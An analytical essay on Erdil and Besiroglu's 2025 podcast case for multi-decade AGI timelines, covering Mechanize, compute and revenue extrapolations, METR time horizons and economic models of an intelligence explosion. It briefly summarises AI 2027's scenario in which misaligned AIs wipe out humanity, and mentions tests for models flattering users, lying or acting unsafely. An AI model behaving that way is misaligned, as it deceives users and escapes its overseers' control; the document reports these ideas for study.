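# Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's "AGI is still 30 years away" interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast

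## The interview, its speakers and their forecast

"AGI is still 30 years away" is a three-hour interview that Dwarkesh Patel published on his podcast on 17 April 2025. The guests were Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers who had spent years forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, and were leaving to run Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all areas, was decades off and that AI would not advance rapidly by improving itself. They also argued that AI would eventually make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Few people hold all these views, since forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy tend to expect it soon.

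Patel discloses on the episode's page an angel investment in Mechanize, an early stake bought with personal money. This is a possible conflict of interest, though Patel argues against the guests through most of the opening discussion of timelines.

Epoch AI was founded in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, a Fortune report by Dyos (2025). Besiroglu was one of seven founders, along with Jaime Sevilla, who became its director. The founders wrote in *Announcing Epoch* that they aimed to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The institute became a standard source of data on how much computing power goes into AI models, even among people who disagree about most other things.

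Those users include the people behind AI 2027, a scenario that Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote with three co-authors. Patel had interviewed Alexander and Kokotajlo about it two weeks earlier. In the scenario, a leading American AI company trains its models above all to write code and do AI research. The models speed up the company's research, so each new model arrives sooner and is better at research than the last. By early 2027 the models outdo the best human programmers, and by the end of that year they are superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every intellectual task. Competition with China discourages anyone from stopping to check whether the systems' goals match those of their makers. In one ending the AIs wipe out humanity around 2030, and in the other the United States slows down long enough to keep control.

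Nearly every step in that chain happens inside an AI company, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu give the central role to the rest of the economy.

### The dates they gave

Patel asked when the guests expected a drop-in remote worker, an AI that can do everything a person can do in a computer-based job. Erdil answered "around 2045" and specified that he meant "literally everything". Besiroglu asked whether Patel meant everything or most things. For everything, he said to shade Erdil's prediction "by five years or by 20% or something". Taking off five years gives 2040, and taking 20% off a twenty-year wait gives 2041.

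So neither guest predicted thirty years. The date implied by the title is about ten years later than Erdil's and about fifteen years later than Besiroglu's. The summary on the episode's page, which lists "2045+ timelines" for both, is also wrong about Besiroglu.

The definition is very strict, which is a large part of why the forecast date is so late. If an AI could handle 95% of what remote workers do but kept failing at the rest, the forecast would still be unfulfilled, even though many people would have noticed a change in their jobs. Neither guest gave a date for "most things" in that exchange, and neither attached a probability or a range to the date for everything.

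In a four-hour debate with his colleague Matthew Barnett on Epoch's podcast in March 2025, Erdil had forecast when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year and stay there, against the usual 2 or 3%. He reportedly gave a median of 2055 to 2060, and Barnett 2035 to 2040. It makes sense for the growth date to be later than the remote-worker date, because firms have to adopt a technology before it affects national output, and a lot of output comes from physical work that a remote worker can't do.

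In the same debate, however, Erdil reportedly put AI that can do any remote job about 30 years away, near 2055, down from about 40 years in an exchange of November 2023. That would explain the podcast's title, but it would also mean that his date moved by a decade within weeks. These March figures are second-hand, from a summary of a long recording, so it is unclear whether Erdil changed position or was speaking loosely on one of the two occasions. Either way, 2045 is best read as "a couple of decades".

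### Four claims, and the terms they need

The position comes apart into four claims:

1. Automating all remote work will take decades, because AI still lacks several abilities that jobs require and the computing power behind past advances is getting harder to add.
2. Better software alone will not send AI progress into a runaway.
3. Broad automation, meaning AI that takes over ordinary work throughout the economy, will bring explosive growth.
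4. Hastening that outcome is good.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. Barnett expects the transformation about twenty years sooner than Erdil does and still co-founded Mechanize, so the company evidently doesn't depend on the 2045 date.

Explosive growth here means economic growth of about 30% a year or more. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

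An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability once AI does the research that improves AI. AI 2027 describes one. The most disputed version is the software-only singularity, in which better algorithms drive all the growth while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If that can happen, the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations would not prevent a sudden jump in capability.

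Besiroglu dislikes the term "intelligence explosion", and told Patel that using it is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Raw physical power did increase enormously, but agriculture, transport, law and finance also changed over the same period, and people moved from the countryside into cities. Focusing on horsepower would leave out most of what made growth speed up. Besiroglu expects very smart AI systems to play a similar role, as one part of a broader change.

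The comparison rests on the idea of complementary inputs, which need each other, so that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. A restaurant kitchen with one stove gains a lot from a second cook but almost nothing from a tenth, however talented, because the tenth has to wait for a burner. Erdil and Besiroglu think intelligence is like the cooks. If a vast amount of it were added while everything else stayed the same, shortages of things like chips, experiments, data and factories would soon limit what it could achieve.

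The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *You Better Mechanize* that people also use good reasoning to remove bottlenecks. A clever enough cook who is limited by having one stove, for example, finds a way to buy a second. The horsepower comparison is weakest here, because AI that does AI research might design better AI, whereas a steam engine could not design a better steam engine. The analogy explains what Erdil and Besiroglu believe, but it can't show that they are right, because that depends on how severely the other inputs limit progress, and how quickly.

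### Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company on the same day as the interview. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, they said they would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data, with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". They considered AI models unreliable, and said that models lost track of long tasks and could not carry out long plans without making mistakes that derailed them. Their remedy was reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training in which a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and shifts towards whatever earned good grades. Teaching office work this way requires simulated offices, with tasks that take a long time, involve other people and get interrupted.

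The founders estimated the size of the market by adding up wages, which came to about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. They wrote that they were betting most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center", an allusion to a phrase of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Dyos reported Besiroglu as saying that the immediate focus was white-collar work, since manual labour would need robots. Besides Patel, the investors included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher. The launch text that Mowshowitz copied also lists Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, but the version now on the company's site does not.

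People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI took it badly. Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, replied to Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) quotes an Epoch director who posted, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis."

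Some critics, several of whose reactions Mowshowitz collected, objected to the aim itself. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, compared rushing to automate the economy with rushing to superintelligence. Kulveit worried about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy and institutions. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, saw one more entrant in the race to AGI, with a more explicit goal of replacing workers.

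Others objected to who was doing it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the AI safety community keeps identifying levers of power over AI, such as tests for the most worrying capabilities, and that somebody then grabs them. A good test of whether AI can do some job also gives AI companies a target to train towards. Some also worried about trust, because a forecasting institute benefits from hiring people with differing views and talking frankly with outsiders, and both get harder if staff may leave to make money from what they learned. This worry was stronger because Epoch had taken money from donors concerned about AI risk.

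Barnett denied any misuse of that money. He said that none of it had gone into the company, that no grant he knew of came with a condition about slowing AI down, and that the founders did not plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks or datasets. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had never been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, agreed that they had never seemed opposed to acceleration. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, countered by quoting Sevilla as having written three months earlier that AI risks were serious and worth preparing for.

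The charge of betrayal looks weak insofar as it depends on a broken promise. Epoch's founding statement commits the institute to better forecasts, and someone can study a risk in good faith and conclude that it is small. Ngo's complaint is about the effects of the work rather than any pledge, so this doesn't answer it.

A few people worried about AI risk were pleased about Mechanize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, wanted more effort to go into specialised automation and less into general superintelligence, and thought Mechanize might be a step in that direction. Ngo answered that its product was one of the least specialised any company had ever pitched. An AI that handles long, vaguely specified tasks and coordinates with colleagues is close to what most people mean by AGI.

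Mowshowitz thinks the disagreement is largely about when superintelligence will arrive. If it is far away, automating practical work mostly makes life better in the meantime, but if it is near, that automation brings it nearer and leaves less time to prepare. Kulveit's objection doesn't depend on timing, because people could lose their influence just as surely over forty years as over four years.

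Sevilla stayed at Epoch. In the argument after the launch, Sevilla took a personal position close to the founders', favouring faster AI development on balance and worrying more about concentrated power and gradual disempowerment than about a violent takeover. Sevilla gave the institute's formal answer in June, writing in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch was "not a company incubator" and took no side on whether advancing AI benefits society. Sevilla cited Mechanize and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that another Epoch co-founder had left to start, as ventures built on opposite beliefs. Staff who wanted to make money from work done at Epoch might have to negotiate a fair price for it. Sevilla also conceded an earlier lapse over FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for it, and Epoch had told only those contributors who asked.

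Mechanize has since narrowed its scope considerably. By September 2025 it was starting with environments for AI coding agents and offering software engineers $500,000 salaries to build them, according to AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article. Two unnamed sources said it was already working with Anthropic. Barber and Denain, in an Epoch newsletter, describe such environments as central to how the leading companies now train models, and cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year.

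Mechanize sells AI companies bundles of tasks, which they use to train models or to measure them. For its engineers, it compares a task to the take-home assignment a job applicant might get, with a prompt, enough time and room to build something complicated, and a grader that scores the result. In May 2026 Mechanize still gave software engineering as its current focus and the automation of all valuable work as its long-term goal. A month later it was advertising for engineers at $300,000 to $400,000, and for an alignment researcher at $500,000. Mechanize's *Research Engineer, Alignment* describes the researcher's job as building tests that catch models flattering users, lying or acting unsafely. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a news aggregator's page, lists a $9.1 million funding round in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, but the page is weak evidence for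 a number that large.

The choice of coding is awkward for the founders' argument that Mechanize is a bet on ordinary work. Coding is ordinary work that millions of people do, but AI 2027 also puts it at the start of its chain of events, because AI companies can immediately use a better coding agent in their own research. This matters little if Erdil and Besiroglu are right that software alone can't cause runaway AI progress, but if they are wrong, their company is selling AI labs something that would bring that progress closer.

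## Why they expect full automation of remote work to take decades

Twenty years seems like a long wait mainly to people in the AI field. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published nine days after the interview, Erdil (2025) pointed out that the economist William Nordhaus still thinks the wait could be more than a century, while Amodei thinks AI may surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. Erdil also put the chance that AI automates all remote work within ten years at about 30%.

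### Capabilities and computing power

Besiroglu starts his argument by noting that, over about a decade, developers increased the computing power used to train the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This produced roughly three big capabilities: first playing complex games such as Go and Dota, then sophisticated language, and then abstract reasoning, along with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is about one capability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude.

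Besiroglu suggested that automating remote work might require several more capabilities: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does. At the past rate of about three orders of magnitude of compute per capability, those three would take nine more. He thinks compute can grow by only three or four before data centres, power plants and chip factories take up a sizeable fraction of world output. That would be enough for one more capability, and the rest would have to wait for cheaper chips or a bigger economy.

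I wouldn't put much weight on the count itself.

This estimate rests on three examples, and someone who counted translation, speech recognition and image generation separately would conclude that each new capability takes much less compute. Nobody knows how many capabilities are missing or whether they will arrive one at a time.

Mowshowitz replied that algorithms are also getting more efficient. A method that needs a tenth of the computing power has the same effect as ten times as many chips, so developers could keep making progress even if they ran short of affordable hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument therefore holds only if better algorithms depend on more hardware, as they believe.

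Patel also raised a different objection, taken from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: current models may already be general intelligences that their makers are holding back, for example by never training them on an office's email and chat. Removing such a handicap can take little computing power. Patel estimated that turning a language model into a chatbot, or teaching it to reason, took about 1% of the computing power already used to train it.

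Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training data and ways to make models run fast enough to practise. Agency might look just as simple in three or five years, after a lot of work that nobody would remember. Mowshowitz thought this example supported the case for faster progress, since a seemingly insurmountable problem had become easy within a decade. Erdil had a better example in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess from scratch. It looked like the start of something general, but the approach didn't work well when people tried it on mathematics at the time.

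Developers are still buying hardware. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion. Not all of this goes on AI, but the $725 billion expected for 2026 is already between 0.6% and 0.7% of world output, so another tenfold increase would take it to 6 or 7%. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Besiroglu's ceiling looks about right if growth in computing power has to come from higher spending alone, though cheaper chips raise it.

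### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that what is hard for humans is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers could multiply hundred-digit numbers long before they could do almost anything else of interest, yet robots still struggle with things any toddler can do. Besiroglu's explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to optimise movement and perception, perhaps 100,000 years for advanced language, and almost no time for chess. People are therefore bad at chess in absolute terms, and a machine doesn't need to be very good to beat them.

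Human tests are misleading when people apply them to AI. A person who wins programming contests is probably a good engineer, because the two abilities go together in people, but an AI model can be better at contests than at engineering. Besiroglu's example was o3-mini, an OpenAI model that seemed to be the best at contest problems in early 2025 but not the best at helping people write software.

Erdil applied the same reasoning to jobs. He said that booking flights, which people imagine to be a travel agent's job, takes up a small part of the working day and that the rest calls on many other skills. An AI model can also be much better at explaining a task than at doing it. Anthropic's Claude could probably tell a player how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the game Pokémon Red, but it got stuck there for 48 hours when it played the game itself.

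Patel objected that long-term planning separates humans from other animals. If so, it evolved recently, and Moravec's paradox predicts that AI should master it quickly. Erdil disagreed. He thinks that other animals already pursue long-term goals, and that humans pulled ahead mostly because language and culture gave them much better data to learn from. He also thinks that an AI with an animal's abilities might already be AGI.

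The AI 2027 team agreed with Erdil and Besiroglu on much of what AI still lacked, but disagreed about how hard it would be to add. In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at everything except long-horizon agency, meaning tasks that take a great many steps, and mainly needed training in that.

Mowshowitz also objected to using full automation as the standard, because AI that does 90% of a job already matters a great deal. If the remaining 10% still needs a person, one worker can do what ten did before. Much of the economic effect could therefore come well before full automation.

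### How the tests turned out

Patel's main evidence for progress on agency came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI is likely to complete half the time. A month before the interview, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put this horizon at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. Patel said the horizon was doubling every seven months.

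The horizon has since grown faster. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months implies almost exactly that rate. At Patel's doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have reached only about six hours.

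Erdil objected in the interview that METR's tasks are compact, self-contained and easy to score, whereas a researcher gets vague instructions and an enormous codebase. METR's update supports him here. METR added tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

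AI's time horizons are also much shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the real horizon were also doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

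The measurements have problems, but these don't explain away the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth since the interview has been above 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

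The guests also named their own tests. Erdil complained that AI systems couldn't properly book a flight and expected them to manage it by the end of 2025, though neither guest thought this would mean much. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI's Operator, an AI that uses a web browser, was already booking flights.

Besiroglu said his view would change substantially if AI could download an arbitrary new game from Steam, an online game store, and finish it without having trained on tutorials for it. The nearest published test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), reported that people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to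 OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

The ARC games cover the part of Besiroglu's test that involves playing an unfamiliar game, and models went from almost nothing to a high score on them in eight months. But they are small, turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid. A Steam game may last dozens of hours and be set in a detailed 3D world that keeps moving while the player thinks. Such games depend much more on perception and long-term coherence, the abilities that should come late according to Moravec's paradox.

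Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a human mathematician. Patel objected that such models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu replied that this was a long time, given how much text the models had produced.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) says Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof contains a completely new construction, which is what Erdil had said was missing.

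In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the Unique Games proof is better evidence that AI can have new ideas of its own.

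Erdil and Besiroglu can still fairly say that Moravec's paradox predicts fast progress in mathematics, as Besiroglu did at the time. But they also cited AI's lack of new ideas as evidence that it was far from automating research, and that evidence no longer holds.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a date

In the interview, Erdil showed that extrapolation can give almost any answer, depending on which trend you choose. His example was that AI had automated only a tiny fraction of the economy, and that extending this trend would put full automation centuries away, a conclusion he rejected. Mowshowitz nonetheless criticized the example, comparing it to dismissing Covid in February 2020 because there were few cases, since exponential growth always looks small at first.

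His essay settles on revenue, and first works out how much of it would correspond to automating all remote work:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. This comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion.
3. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so Erdil lowers the figure to $20 trillion.

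He then uses Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, as a proxy for the industry. Customers spent about $100 billion on its AI chips in 2024, and $20 trillion is 200 times that, or between seven and eight doublings. At roughly one doubling a year, Nvidia's revenue would reach the threshold in seven to eight years.

Erdil expects full automation to take longer because fast growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the annual rate. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic. He chose a path between linear and exponential growth, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling.

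He says the exact figure doesn't matter, because any slowdown gives a wait of several decades. This is wrong, because the multi-decade forecast depends on a fairly sharp slowdown. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and seven are needed. All seven take 26 years if growth slows by 30% per doubling, but 15 years if it slows by 20% and only about ten if it slows by 10%.

The threshold is also questionable, because an AI that can do a job won't necessarily bring in as much revenue as the people who used to do it were paid in wages. Spreadsheets do arithmetic that would once have taken millions of clerks, but their makers earn far less than those clerks would have been paid. If competition makes AI labour cheap, full automation could arrive with revenue far below $20 trillion. Erdil's best defence is that computing power will be too scarce for AI labour to be cheap, at least at first.

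AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than the trend in Nvidia's revenue. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) was in the $10 billion range and still growing tenfold a year. By August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

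Besiroglu gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue and said that this wouldn't change his mind much, but that $500 billion would. Erdil added that people pay trillions for oil, but oil isn't about to transform the economy. A company that started at $10 billion in revenue and grew five- to sevenfold a year would pass $100 billion in 14 to 17 months and $500 billion in 24 to 29. Erdil would expect growth to slow well before then, which should be possible to check within the next two years.

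### The computing power of a brain

Erdil's remaining argument is about the hardware needed to run trained AI workers. He disagrees with the common expectation that AI will do any job far faster and more cheaply than a person as soon as it can do the job at all. He thinks this advantage shrinks as AI moves on to tasks that human brains are good at. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks like the ones OpenAI's Deep Research does.

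AI models also still need more data than people do to learn the same thing. Erdil therefore expects that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. As a natural point for AI work to overtake human work, he takes the moment when the world's AI systems have more computing power than all human brains. The calculation uses FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

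- In 20 years, if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- Spending $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year. Dividing by the 32 million seconds in a year gives about 10²⁶ FLOP per second.
- A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so eight billion brains perform about 10²⁵, a tenth of what the money would buy.

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips combined could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to only four million human brains.

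The weak step in the argument is assuming that automating remote work would take as much computing power as all human brains. If one person in ten did remote work, for 40 hours of a 168-hour week, replacing them would take about a fortieth of that. This is about 50 times what Nvidia's chips could do in 2024, compared with 2,000 times for all human brains. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary by orders of magnitude, and better algorithms could reduce what AI needs. The arithmetic could therefore support an estimate of ten years as easily as one of 20.

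Erdil cites the AI industry's revenue per chip as evidence that AI doesn't yet use computing power better than people do. In early 2025 the world had the equivalent of a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and the AI industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 per H100, close to world output per person. Erdil assigns the brain roughly the computing power of an H100, so the industry was earning about as much per unit of computing power as people were. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved enormously, and Erdil didn't expect it to rise dramatically before AI automated much of the economy.

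Anthropic's growth is some evidence against that prediction. A company whose revenue grows tenfold in a year needs ten times the computing capacity to keep revenue per chip constant, but the four big spenders raised their capital spending by only 77%. Anthropic's own revenue per chip has probably risen, but the company may have taken a larger share of the world's chips, so its growth doesn't show whether revenue per chip rose across the industry.

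### Later forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, at first moved their dates back. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

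Lifland, Halstead and colleagues became much more confident in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to Erdil's drop-in remote worker, which he had given a 30% chance of arriving by 2035.

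The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now inferred, which is a reason to distrust the model's new dates as well as its old ones.

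Others have moved in the same direction. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, found that AI was better at AI research and improving faster than he had realised. This moved him only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after AI takes over the research.

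## Whether AI can speed up its own research without more hardware

A shortage of computing power for experiments is also the main reason Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that AI research would keep accelerating once AIs did it. Patel described the opposing case as a loop. AI researchers working on software find ways to run AI with less computing power, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who find further savings. Experiments also need less computing power, so the researchers can test more ideas. Besiroglu thought this was a decent way to look at the problem, and guessed that matching the original GPT-4 had become about a hundred times cheaper since its release.

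The loop could still peter out, because researchers find the easy savings first.

### The condition for acceleration

The work behind Besiroglu's answer is in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, for example how many hours of human-level research a given amount of computing produces. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of A. On the right, β describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as efficiency rises, and λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress.

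Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. Research effort is then E = cA, and the equation becomes:

(1/A) dA/dt = θc^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. This condition is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

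If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though physical limits would prevent that. If β is 1.2 instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

Epoch's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. Epoch converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. But running tests takes computing power, so this measure of effort includes experiments as well as thinking, and the returns to thinking alone are presumably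 lower.

Epoch also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each, it had a single average growth rate and measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. All four median estimates of r were above 1, but none significantly. The vision data measure the computing power needed for training and the reinforcement learning data measure the amount of practice needed, whereas the loop depends on how much computing power a finished AI needs to run. Besiroglu called the estimates ambiguous, which seems right, though they are much higher than Epoch's figure of about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole.

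### Adding experiments

So far, the model treats thinking as the only input, but researchers also need experimental compute, the computing power they use to test ideas.

Economists often describe two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Tom Davidson applies one to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

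Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With equal weights and K fixed at 1, the pace then cannot exceed (1/2)^(1/ρ). This limit is 2^2.5, or about 6, for ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32, for ρ = −0.2.

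An Epoch post that Davidson quotes takes an elasticity of 0.7, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, from a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. If AI research were like that, an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed it up only about sixfold. The formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
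| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

A cap on effective research effort also rules out sustained acceleration, no matter how large λ is. Once effort stops growing, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

Nobody had measured the elasticity for AI research, so Besiroglu offered indirect evidence. Traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in step with hardware. Progress in AI algorithms sped up in the deep learning era, just as developers began using far more computing power. New methods tend to come from companies with a lot of chips rather than from universities. Several of the most important methods were ways to use chips better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, does this by processing text in parallel.

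Patel doubted that the correlation showed causation, and noted that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck, so a well-run lab can beat a richer one that wastes its chips. That's a fair reply, but Besiroglu's evidence has other explanations, such as that companies with the most chips also hire many of the best researchers. Besiroglu admitted that the data were poor, because companies rarely expand one input greatly without changing the other.

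In his essay, Erdil adds that many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, so software progress might not continue at its present rate without more hardware. He also expects a researcher's job to be about as hard to automate as other remote work. But he calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

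Patel asked Besiroglu how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027, and Besiroglu answered "Quite high". With so little time to add chips, software would have to account for most of the progress. Erdil's 10% estimate is consistent with this answer because both guests thought AGI was unlikely to arrive that early. Someone who now expects AGI within a year or two therefore can't simply adopt the 10%.

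### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson gives several reasons to distrust the factory numbers. The numbers come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while the loop would increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to find new ways to use whatever has become abundant. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in this way within weeks.

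The factory estimates also describe what happens when firms get more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. The eight were friends of the forecasters, so they aren't a representative sample, but their answers suggest that better judgment about which experiments to run can make up for a lot of computing power.

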